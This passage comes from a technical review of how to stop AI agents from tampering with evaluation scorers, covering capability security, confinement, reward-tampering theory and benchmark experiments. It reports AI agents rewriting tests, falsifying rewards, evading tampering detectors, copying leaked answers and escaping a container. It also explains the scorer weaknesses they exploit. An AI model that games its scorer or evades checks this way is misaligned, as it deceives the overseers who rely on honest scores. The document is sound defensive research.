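The scorer in the 40-test example is in much the same position as the compiler. The harness gives it authority to read the hidden tests and write the score, and it takes its input from the agent. Suppose the agent can't directly edit the tests, the scorer or the score. If the scorer loads the repaired program into its own process, that program still runs with all of the scorer's rights. When the program tries to write to the score file, the kernel allows it because the request comes from the scorer's process, which has permission to write there.

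This is worse than what happened at Tymshare because the agent supplies code, while the user there supplied only a file name. Hardy calls the Trojan horse the "companion problem" of the confused deputy. A program runs with the authority of the person who runs it, and a malicious program can abuse that authority. A scorer that runs submitted code has both problems, and published audits have found benchmarks with this weakness.

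A scorer can also be a confused deputy without running any of the agent's code. In the Lean task from Terminal-Bench 3, the agent had no access to the proof checker's configuration, but its submission contained a setting for the checker, and the scorer, which did have access, applied it.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes a program's permissions (what it can access directly) from its authority, which includes everything it can cause through other programs. An access matrix shows only permissions. The entry for the agent and the reported score can be "None" even though the agent has complete authority over the score, because the agent's code controls what the scorer does.

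With capabilities, the scorer could start the repaired program separately and give it two references, one to the test's input and one to a place for its output. The scorer would then compare the output with the expected result, which the repaired program could never access. Harness developers can do something similar on Unix-like systems, where a program that opens a file receives a number, called a file descriptor, that it can pass to another program. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* solve the compiler problem this way. The program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited rights and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

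The drawback is that someone has to rewrite any test that calls functions inside the program directly, so that the test and the program communicate only through inputs and outputs. The scorer also has to treat the output as an answer to check. If it accepted a printed line announcing that all 40 tests had passed, the agent would control the score again, even though every access was legitimate. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) points out that this limit applies to agents in general, because a capability determines which functions an agent may call but not whether a particular call is right. Miller and colleagues likewise say that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it. A program that tries all of its capabilities until one works can still be fooled.

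### What a program must start with to be confined

In 1973 Lampson described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. *User and Process Identity in Access Control* summarizes the confinement problem as preventing that program from leaking the data to the program's owner. A harness that runs a repaired program on hidden tests is in the customer's position, because it has to give some of the test data to an untrusted program.

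Capability systems have a simple answer to the part of the problem that concerns rights. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are three programs. Alice can give Bob a reference to Carol only if Alice already holds references to both, so passing references can never connect two groups of programs that started out unconnected. As Miller and colleagues put it, an operator who doesn't trust Bob simply refrains from giving Alice access to Bob. The operator can check that a group of programs is confined by looking only at the references that lead out of it.

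EROS, a research operating system, turned this check into a routine part of starting a program. It was a redesign of KeyKOS, the capability system that Hardy worked on. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains the procedure:

1. A developer obtains an empty "constructor", a piece of trusted system code that will create copies of the developer's program.
2. The developer installs the capabilities that every new copy should start with, and then seals the constructor so that nobody can add more.
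3. Before running the program, a customer asks the constructor whether a new copy would have any capability to the outside world other than those the customer provides.
4. If the answer is no, the customer supplies storage and processor time, and the constructor creates the copy.

The answer takes the same short time however large the program is, because it depends only on the initial capabilities and doesn't require anyone to read the program's code. But the customer must know that the constructor is genuine, and can check this with another trusted component, the metaconstructor. Shapiro concedes that an attacker could deceive a customer by substituting fakes for both.

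A confined program may start with some capabilities that the customer didn't provide, as long as they are transitively read-only. Read-only access alone isn't enough, because a read-only folder might contain a writable capability to something outside, which the program could fetch and use. EROS has "weak" capabilities to prevent this. According to UNSW's *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), any capability a program fetches through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak itself. A harness could use a weak capability to share a large library with every program under test.

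Miller and colleagues cite Shapiro and Sam Weber's formal verification of the EROS confinement mechanism, from 2000. It covers any capability system that controls the transfer of data and capabilities independently. The seL4 proof of authority confinement goes further because it applies to the C code of a working kernel. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues illustrate its use in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* with a device that connects a terminal to one of two separate networks at a time. A full copy of Linux routes the traffic. Nobody could verify all of that code, but the proof shows that it can change only what its capabilities allow. A small manager program has access to both networks and restarts Linux with new capabilities each time the device changes networks. The manager has too much authority for the proof to cover it, and an evaluation harness probably would too.

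Data is harder to confine than rights. In an email quoted in Brunswick's *Re* (2005), Shapiro says that absolute confinement of data is impossible because programs can pass information through covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication. But a capability can't travel through a covert channel. An outside program could get a confined program to use a capability on its behalf, but only until someone stopped the confined program. It is therefore easier to keep the agent from writing to the score than from learning anything about the 40 hidden tests.

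### Deciding in advance whether a right can spread

An operator might want to know before a run whether the agent could ever gain write access to the score. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every protection system.

Their model consists of an access matrix and a finite set of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if so, performs a fixed sequence of basic operations. A basic operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

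> If *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file).

A starting configuration is unsafe for a right *r* if some sequence of commands from it ends with a command that enters *r* into a cell that didn't already contain it. Such a leak isn't necessarily bad, because sharing is often the purpose of a system. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trustworthy subjects from the matrix before checking whether the configuration is safe. In the 40-test example, the operator would delete the harness, and could delete the scorer only if the scorer were not a confused deputy.

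The proof shows that these commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. Another right marks the machine's position on the tape and its current state. Every move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. A particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can determine in every case whether a right will leak.

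Restricting the commands makes the question decidable. If each command performs only one basic operation, it can't both create an object and enter rights to it, so creating many objects doesn't help to spread a right. Harrison and colleagues show that the shortest sequence leading up to a leak then has at most

*g*(|*S*₀| + 1)(|*O*₀| + 1) + 1

commands, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, |*S*₀| is the initial number of subjects and |*O*₀| is the initial number of objects, including the subjects. The policy for the 40 tests had four subjects, five other objects and five kinds of right (read, write, run, start and append), so the limit would be 5 × 5 × 10 + 1 = 251 commands. But real systems don't satisfy the restriction. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

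The take-grant model is a more useful case. A subject can take rights from another subject or grant that subject its own rights, but only if it has a specific right to do so. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with showing, also in 1976, that the question can be answered quickly for a specific system of this kind. The operating-systems survey lists seL4 as a system that combines capabilities with the take-grant model.

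| Restriction on the system | Is there a procedure? | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes | Probably exponential in the worst case |
| One basic operation per command | Yes | Polynomial in the size of the matrix, for any given set of commands |
| Take-grant rules | Yes | Proportional to the size of the system |

Harrison and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving a particular system safe. A harness is a favorable case for such a proof because it has few subjects and the agent rarely needs to create anything with rights outside its own sandbox. Alhindi's design fixes every capability before the system starts, so an operator can list everything each agent can reach. But the list covers only permissions, and an agent that gains no rights can still determine its score if the scorer trusts the agent's code.

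### Objections about confinement and revocation

For decades, many security researchers believed that capability systems couldn't confine programs. Much of this belief goes back to W. E. Boebert's 1984 argument about military secrecy rules. Under these rules, a program may read only data classified at or below its own clearance, and may write only to data at or above it, so secrets can't move to a lower level.

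Boebert imagined a program with low clearance, which can write to a low area of memory, and a program with high clearance, which can read that area. The low program stores its capability for writing to the low area in the area itself. The high program reads the capability and can then copy secrets into the low area, which breaks the rules even though every step is permitted.

Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument applies to the machine he described, but not that it applies to capability systems in general. KeyKOS and EROS treat reading data and reading capabilities as different operations. If the high program may read data but not capabilities from the low area, it can't obtain the capability stored there. The attack remains possible in systems where capabilities are strings of bits that programs can copy like any other data.

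Access tokens for online services are usually strings that work for anyone who has them. If one appears in a log the agent can read, the agent can use it, whatever the operator intended. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) avoids this by having a broker carry out approved actions with short-lived credentials, so the agent never holds any credentials itself.

Critics also argued that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues agree that this is literally true, but say that access can still be revoked using a method David Redell described in 1974. Suppose the agent should have access to the submission slot for one hour. The harness creates a small program called a forwarder, which passes messages to the slot, and gives the agent a reference only to the forwarder. After an hour, the harness disables the forwarder. The agent still has its reference, but the reference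 no longer leads to the slot. The same is true for any background process the agent started and gave the reference to.

These extra steps could slow a system down, but KeyKOS and EROS avoid most of the slowdown by storing where the chains of references lead. EROS also introduced revocation through version numbers on objects and on the capabilities that point to them, according to *Case Study* (2023), which describes a later capability design for Linux. Neither method can make an agent forget test data it has already read.

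Miller and Shapiro think the old impossibility arguments failed because they considered only permissions. When the forwarder stops, the agent still has permission to send it messages but no longer has authority over the slot. An analysis of the matrix alone would miss that change.

These replies didn't convince everyone. Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*. Jerry Leichter praised the paper but complained that it answers objections by adding extensions to the capability model, in a 2015 exchange quoted in a mailing-list post also titled *Capability Myths Demolished* (Frantz, 2015). His complaint is reasonable for the reply to Boebert, which works only if the system keeps capabilities and data apart, but less so for the forwarder, which consists of ordinary capabilities and predates the paper by 29 years.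 Someone choosing a system for a harness should check whether it keeps capabilities apart from data, because the name "capability" doesn't guarantee it.

### Integrity models and the problem of untrusted input

The secrecy rules in Boebert's example control who can learn information, but a score mainly needs protection against change. Keeping the 40 tests secret doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the result, and an honest agent can still get an accurate score on tests that everyone has read.

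In 1977, Kenneth Biba, at the research organization MITRE, published an integrity model that reverses the secrecy rules. Each program and object has an integrity level. A program may read only from its own level or above and write only to its own level or below, so unreliable data can't contaminate reliable data. In the 40-test example, the scorer, the tests and the score would have a high level, and the agent and its submission a low one. The agent then couldn't write to any high-level object, but the scorer couldn't read the submission it has to score. Biba also considered a version in which a program may read low-level data but drops to that level when it does. The scorer could then read the submission, but after that it could no longer write the score.

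David Clark and David Wilson (1987) proposed a model based on commercial bookkeeping that allows for untrusted input. Protected data may change only through certified procedures, and each person may run only particular procedures on particular data. A procedure that receives untrusted input must turn it into valid data or reject it. The model also separates duties by barring whoever certifies a procedure from running it.

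A scorer fits this description well. It turns an untrusted submission into a trusted score, and it has to reject the submission if the tests crash. It should be the only program that can write the score. The access rules can enforce that, but people have to certify that the scorer itself is correct. For the 40 tests, that includes judging whether a program with a disabled assertion should pass.

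## Reward tampering in reinforcement learning: blocking the path or removing the motive

Access controls, capabilities and integrity rules limit an agent's ability to tamper with its score, but they don't affect whether it has a reason to try. Reinforcement learning (RL) creates that reason, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, and rewriting failing tests can earn more than fixing the code.

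In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out that something physical has to compute every reward. Even the score of a board game depends on a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware. They suggested formally verifying parts of the system and using a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal, but warned that such engineering can't catch every bug.

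They also suggested a way to address the motive. If an agent plans ahead, developers could base its reward on the future it plans as well as the state it has reached. The original reward function could then penalize a plan to replace it while it is still in use. After the replacement, it could no longer penalize the agent.

Researchers often call this kind of tampering wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary reward hacking, where the measurement works as designed but captures the goal badly. Reward hacking in this sense (called gaming here) calls for better rewards, while wireheading calls for architectures in which agents can't control their reward signals. Work on the causes of tampering suggests a second remedy, which is to remove the agent's motive to tamper.

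### The two routes from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze tampering with diagrams whose arrows show what can affect what. In the simplest case, two routes lead from an agent's action to its reward:

- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to raise its reward only through the state of the world. In the 40-test example, the agent does this by improving the program so that more tests pass. The other route is to edit the tests.

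In this analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. A protection mechanism eliminates the first condition by removing the arrow from the action to the reward function. The agent may still benefit from different tests, but it can't change them. Everitt and colleagues instead eliminate the second condition. Their agent can still change the reward function, but they redesign its objective so that it gains nothing by doing so.

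Their main method is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. Write *S*ₜ for the state at time *t* and Θₜ for the reward function at that time. A standard agent at time *k* maximizes the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future times. The redesigned agent maximizes the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every future state by the reward function it has at time *k*. Rewriting the tests would then gain the agent nothing, because it evaluates that plan with the original tests, and the program still fails twelve of them.

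This change can have an unwelcome side effect, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a small grid world. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on one square corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

- A standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
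- An agent that uses its current function, and takes into account that a correction would change its later behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current function but plans as if that function would also guide all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.

The guarantee for the last agent assumes that the reward function does not affect the world directly, for example by leading others to expect that the agent will cooperate. It also assumes that the function assigns reward based only on the state of the world, not on what the function looks like.

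An agent can also falsify its observations without changing the reward function. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One solution is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Another is to base it on the agent's internal estimate of the world, which the agent needs to keep accurate for planning. For this second solution, designers must be able to interpret that estimate.

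| Way to raise the score | In the 40-test example | Blocking the path | Removing the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward function | Rewrite the failing tests | Deny write access to the tests | Judge plans by the original tests |
| Falsify its inputs | Make failed tests look like passes | Keep the agent's code away from the test results | Reward the whole history, or the agent's own estimate of whether the bug is fixed |
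| Satisfy a weak test | Disable the assertion | No effect | No effect |

The last row is gaming, which Everitt and colleagues leave to the people who specify the reward.

Everitt and colleagues prefer to remove the motive because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most defenses, including isolation and encryption. The agents that escaped a container at OpenAI in July 2026 are some support for this, although they used a publicly known flaw. But removing the motive has a practical problem, because the redesigned agent has to plan by consulting an explicit reward function. Developers usually train language models by scoring finished attempts and making the successful ones more likely, so the model never consults a reward function that developers could hold fixed. Everitt and colleagues left the step from design principles to practical algorithms for later work.

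### Decoupled approval and the REALab experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind paper, describes a simulator in which nothing protects the reward. An agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch, but in REALab two blocks on the floor store the reward as the distance between them, and the agent can push the blocks like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the reward briefly, and moving the other falsifies it from then on.

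Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a training method. The agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. At each step the method works as follows:

1. The agent's policy, which gives a probability for each action, produces two actions independently.
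2. The agent carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor rates the other, called the query.
4. The training process uses the rating to make the query action more or less likely.

Suppose the supervisor rates an honest repair at 0.7 and rewriting the tests at 0, but rewriting the tests adds 1 to the next rating. With ordinary training, the repair scores 0.7 and the rewriting scores 1, so the agent learns to rewrite the tests. With decoupled approval, the supervisor rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent carries out. If the agent carries out each action half the time, the rewriting adds an average of 0.5 to the rating of either action. The repair then averages 1.2 and the rewriting 0.5, so the agent learns to repair.

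The proof generalizes this example. Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the true rating of query *k* in state *s*, and *c* the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)],

where ∇log π(*k*|*s*) is the direction of change that makes the query more likely. The two expectations in the last term separate because the query is independent of the action that caused the tampering. The average of ∇log π is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must still add up to one. The last term therefore vanishes, and on average the agent learns as if nobody had tampered.

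In the main experiment, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
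| Approval, without decoupling (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Standard RL with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward could also push the blocks, but pushing them didn't affect its training. Its 6% is therefore a reasonable baseline for accidental contact, and one version of decoupled approval matched it. The agent with the secure reward also performed best at the actual task. This experiment gives designers no reason to prefer decoupling when they can protect the reward.

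Penalties remove the motive only for tampering that the detector catches. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on a standard agent it had not seen before, it fired in 98% of episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to evade it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupled approval relies on tampering adding the same amount to the rating whichever action is queried, and Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. The method fails if an action raises its own ratings more than those of other actions, for example by persuading the supervisor that rewriting tests is good practice. The experiments also used a simulated supervisor with access to the true rewards. If the method were applied to a coding agent, a supervisor would have to rate commands that nobody ran, whereas hidden tests are useful because they run the program.

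### Would an advanced agent always intervene?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of its reward because the rewards it receives leave its goal ambiguous. People send a high reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what that was. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. For the 40 tests, the goal could be a working program or a recorded score of 1.00. As long as the scoring is honest, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so the agent cannot tell which is right. If the agent tampers successfully, the high reward that follows confirms the second hypothesis.

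The argument needs several assumptions. The agent has to be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from. The evidence can't settle which hypothesis about the reward is right, so the agent also must not start with a strong bias toward the intended goal. Its range of actions has to be wide enough to let it intervene in how the reward is provided. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that simple systems with restricted actions don't meet this condition, but an agent with internet access may. Finally, the argument assumes that an advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker opponent, such as the people guarding the reward, if winning is possible.

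In an article in The Decoder, researchers behind the paper conclude from this that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That claim goes much further than saying the agent would tamper, and it depends heavily on the last two assumptions. Protection mechanisms address the condition "if winning is possible". A proof like seL4's is meant to make winning impossible for one kind of access, although an agent could still look for a way around the proof's assumptions about hardware and configuration.

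Turner raises a different objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that RL agents do not, in general, optimize reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, and these may produce an agent that cares about working programs or something else. Such an agent could understand how to get more reward and not want to, as a person can know that a drug would be pleasant and still refuse it. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that learn without an explicit model of the world, including common methods for training language models.

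The objection weakens the claim that tampering is inevitable, but it doesn't show that tampering is unlikely. An agent that cares about something other than reward might still want to control its reward, to stop training from changing what it cares about. Policy-gradient methods also reinforce tampering whenever it earns reward, whatever the agent wanted at the time.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that imitate people and agents that consider only the near future, but have concerns about all of them. In REALab, a short horizon did not fully prevent tampering. Agents that maximized immediate approval without decoupling didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered with blocks they came across on the way to the apples. Coding agents have similar opportunities because they often come across their tests while working.

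### What rewarded hacking does to a language model

Researchers can now partly test whether language models learn to pursue reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the scorer rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a model pursuing a high score and one pursuing the task itself behave identically whenever the scorer rewards good work.

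Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the scorer rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. The researchers needed the documents because a model that reads about the scorer's preferences in its prompt may suspect a test. When GPT-5.5 read about them that way, it suspected a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

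Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the scorer was said to reward completion | Broke it when the scorer was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It is more informative than the individual rates because both sets of documents probably made the models think more about honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the scorer against users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents.

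Training a model to cheat on tests makes the effect much larger. The average shift toward the scorer's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat.

Rewarding a model for hacking may also affect behavior unrelated to scoring. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 study from Anthropic as evidence that training on overt hacking increases misaligned behavior on unfamiliar prompts. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so that hacking no longer means defying them. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects.

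An experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, compared several remedies. Researchers trained it on programming problems with a scorer that did not separate the submission from the function that ran the tests, so a submission could replace that function. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, it had learned to do it in every run. The researchers then tested models from each kind of training on problems where the gap was open:

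| Training | Tampering afterwards |
|---|---|
| Gap open, no remedy | 79% |
| Gap closed | About 0% |
| Gap open, penalty from a perfect detector | About 0% |
| Gap open, attempts flagged by a perfect detector discarded | 0.9% |
| Gap open, penalty from a detector with 90% accuracy | 15% |

The perfect detector worked by running the true tests, which the model could not replace, so it was a protected scorer. Less accurate detectors had mixed results. One used the model's internal activations and was right only about 80% of the time during training, but penalties based on it eliminated tampering, possibly because it detected early signs of hacking. Some models learned to exploit flaws in their detectors, as the REALab agent had. Inoculation prompting gave modest and variable protection.

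The row with the gap closed is the most direct evidence on whether protection changes what a model tries to do or only limits what it can do. If protection only limited what a model could do, a model trained behind it might be expected to tamper once the gap opened. The Qwen model didn't tamper, and the REALab agent with the secure reward didn't either, apart from occasional contact. In both cases tampering had never earned a reward, so training had not reinforced it. But both agents were simple, and the Qwen model almost never tampered before training. A more capable model may already tend to tamper before this training starts, or may work out a new way to do it the first time it has the chance.

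Protecting the scorer also can't make a model pursue the task for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the scorer will accept earns full reward, so training cannot penalize it for its reasons. A perfectly secure scorer would reward it too. The researchers did not vary how secure o3's scorers were, so their results don't show how much of the increase came from successful hacks and how much from ordinary practice at meeting scorers' criteria.

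Uesato and colleagues asked in 2020 whether agents could keep an incentive to tamper even when good checks prevented tampering throughout training. The question is still open for frontier models. Protecting rewards in training is worthwhile because it removes one proven way for models to learn tampering, but an evaluator who receives a finished model can't infer from its protected training that it won't tamper with tests it can access.

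## Controlled experiments with protected scorers

Several experiments have measured how well evaluators can protect tests from a model that might tamper with them. They keep the task the same and vary the protections around the scorer. The attackers range from scripts that repeat one fixed trick to leading models told to cheat, so the experiments differ in how much they can show about more capable agents.

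### Locking the scorer and blocking the test data

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen tested two protections, separately and together, on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, recognizing objects in small photographs, and judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive. In each task, the agent edits code that trains a model, and the score measures how well the trained model does on test data. The first protection locks the scorer by computing the score with a clean copy of the scoring code. The second blocks access to the test data, so training code that tries to read it gets an error.

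A scripted attacker tried both to tamper with the scorer and to read the test data in every episode:

| Setting | Tampering succeeded | Answer leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each row covers 240 episodes. With both protections in place, the 95% interval for the attacker's success rate runs from 0 to 3% for each of the two models in the study. But the script makes the same two attempts every time, so the interval measures only how reliably the protections stop those two. The experiment is close to a test of whether the protections work as designed, and its useful finding is that neither can replace the other.

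The study also included unscripted agents, which ran on TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both tiny by current standards. Their prompt asked them to improve the score and did not mention tampering. They tried to alter the scorer in half of the episodes, and the log showed no attempts to read the test data. When the scorer was unlocked, these edits often pushed the reported score well above the true one. No tampering succeeded when the scorer was locked.

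The "half" figure is hard to interpret. An attempt is any edit that changes the scoring script or how it reports its result, so clumsy edits count the same as deliberate ones, and models this small may make many clumsy edits. The figure also pools two versions of the agent, and one may have edited the scorer nearly every time while the other hardly ever did.

Locking the scorer made the median episode 25–31% slower for these agents. Full protection slowed a control agent that changed nothing by about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra scoring runs and checks that an active agent triggers.

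The locked scorer meets Anderson's requirement of being tamperproof with respect to edits to the agent's folder. The block on test data fails his requirement that the check always be invoked, because it monitors file operations inside one process and can miss reads by other programs that the process starts. The study recorded no leakage, but leakage through those reads might not have been logged. The trusted code is also not small, since it relies on large machine-learning libraries and has to load a model that the agent's code trained. The study excludes escapes from the operating system's controls, kernel exploits and side channels.

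A stronger agent would gain nothing by editing an unused copy of the scorer, so that part of the result should hold for stronger agents. The zero in the last row might not hold, because a stronger agent wouldn't be limited to two attacks.

### Thirteen models on tasks with shortcuts

Tests of larger models give a better idea of how often agents take shortcuts on ordinary work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its multi-step tasks include cleaning event logs and training a model on them, using a service's logs to find the cause of a fault, and making a program faster. The instructions never mention cheating or monitoring.

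The unprotected version imitates common practice. The scripts that check the work are in a folder the agent can read, and leftover information about the task is stored beside the input files. A set of fixed rules then searches each run's log for exploits. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs by hand and confirmed exploits in 94% of them, and a review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. After that shared training, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on example answers. The difference in their rates fits the evidence that rewards can teach a model to exploit its scorer, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

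"Exploit" is a broad term in this benchmark. Faking or skipping intermediate steps was the most common kind, at 31%. Answer leakage accounted for 24%, and tampering with the scoring code or its settings for 19%.

Thaman then added four protective measures, one at a time and all together:

| Protection | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or values in intermediate files | 5.2% |
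| A check on every step of the task | 4.4% |
| No leftover information in the agent's file system | 4.1% |
| Scorer outside the sandbox, strict reading of results, write-protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

No single measure removed even half of the exploits, which suggests that the agents were using several different openings. The combined measures left slightly fewer exploits than the approximately 1.3% that would have remained if each measure had worked independently.

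The protections had little effect on honest work. The models completed 83.2% of tasks without them and 82.8% with them, a difference well within the noise. In one example, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, while the honest method takes about eight. Without the file, it solved the task honestly.

When the tasks were made harder to solve honestly, with the median honest solution going from 12 tool calls to 23, all 13 models exploited the available shortcuts more often, even though the shortcuts hadn't changed. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% for the two Claude models that had not exploited any before. Those last two increases are too small to be significant alone, but the pattern across all the models is significant. An exploit rate of zero on easy tasks therefore may not hold on harder ones.

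The fully protected version comes fairly close to meeting Anderson's first two requirements, as long as its sandbox holds. The scorer runs outside the sandbox, recomputes the results itself, and treats anything it can't read as a failure. Nobody tried to make the trusted code small enough to analyze completely.

The study is better evidence about behavior than a script because real models chose their own actions. But the 0.8% measures how often they cheated when nobody had told them to defeat the protections. Thaman expects such protections to bring diminishing returns as models learn to find subtler openings.

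### Moving the scorer to a separate environment

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did tell strong models to cheat. They first separate the scorer from the agent, which software does automatically for each task:

1. It runs the task's reference solution, a worked answer supplied by the benchmark, in a throwaway container.
2. It compares the container's files with the original ones. The files that changed, together with the paths that the tests mention, become the list of expected outputs.
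3. It builds a new sandbox from the original files and adds the scorer. Only files on the list cross over from the agent's sandbox.
4. A model with access to the reference solution checks that the task is still solvable.

The first list is deliberately loose and usually includes the agent's whole working folder. In the 40-test example, it would bring across the repaired program and anything else the agent had left there, including files that might interfere with the tests.

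A contest of up to 15 rounds between two models then tightens the list of outputs and the scorer. In each round, one model has three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task, with full access to the scorer's code. If it succeeds, a second model writes a patch, which can change the scorer, the agent's environment or the list of outputs.

A patch that blocks cheating can also block honest work, so each patch has to pass three checks. A reviewing model rejects patches that weaken the tests, hide them or change what counts as finishing the task. Every stored honest solution must still earn full marks. Finally, a model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the scorer's code has to solve the task from the original instructions.

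The last check catches patches that block honest solutions nobody had stored. For one task, where the agent builds a program that classifies images, all 11 stored solutions still passed after a patch. A new honest solution then failed because it needed a file that the patch had removed from the list. The repairing model put the file back and kept its other changes. Across the benchmark, dropping all three checks reduced Claude Opus 5's honest success from 91% to 71%.

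The contest used GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra, and stronger models then attacked the results. Besides Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues used KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics processors, and SETA, a set of automatically generated command-line tasks. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, as shares of attempts:

| Benchmark and version | Honest success | Attack knowing only the task | Attack with hints about known exploits | Attack with the scorer's code |
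|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, original | 93% | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench, separated | 94% | 30% | 18% | 96% |
| Terminal-Bench, after the contest | 91% | 12% | 5% | 63% |
| KernelBench, original | 99% | 93% | 68% | 98% |
| KernelBench, separated | 100% | 3% | 4% | 93% |
| KernelBench, after the contest | 98% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| SETA, original | 95% | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| SETA, separated | 96% | 63% | 39% | 95% |
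| SETA, after the contest | 90% | 35% | 16% | 74% |

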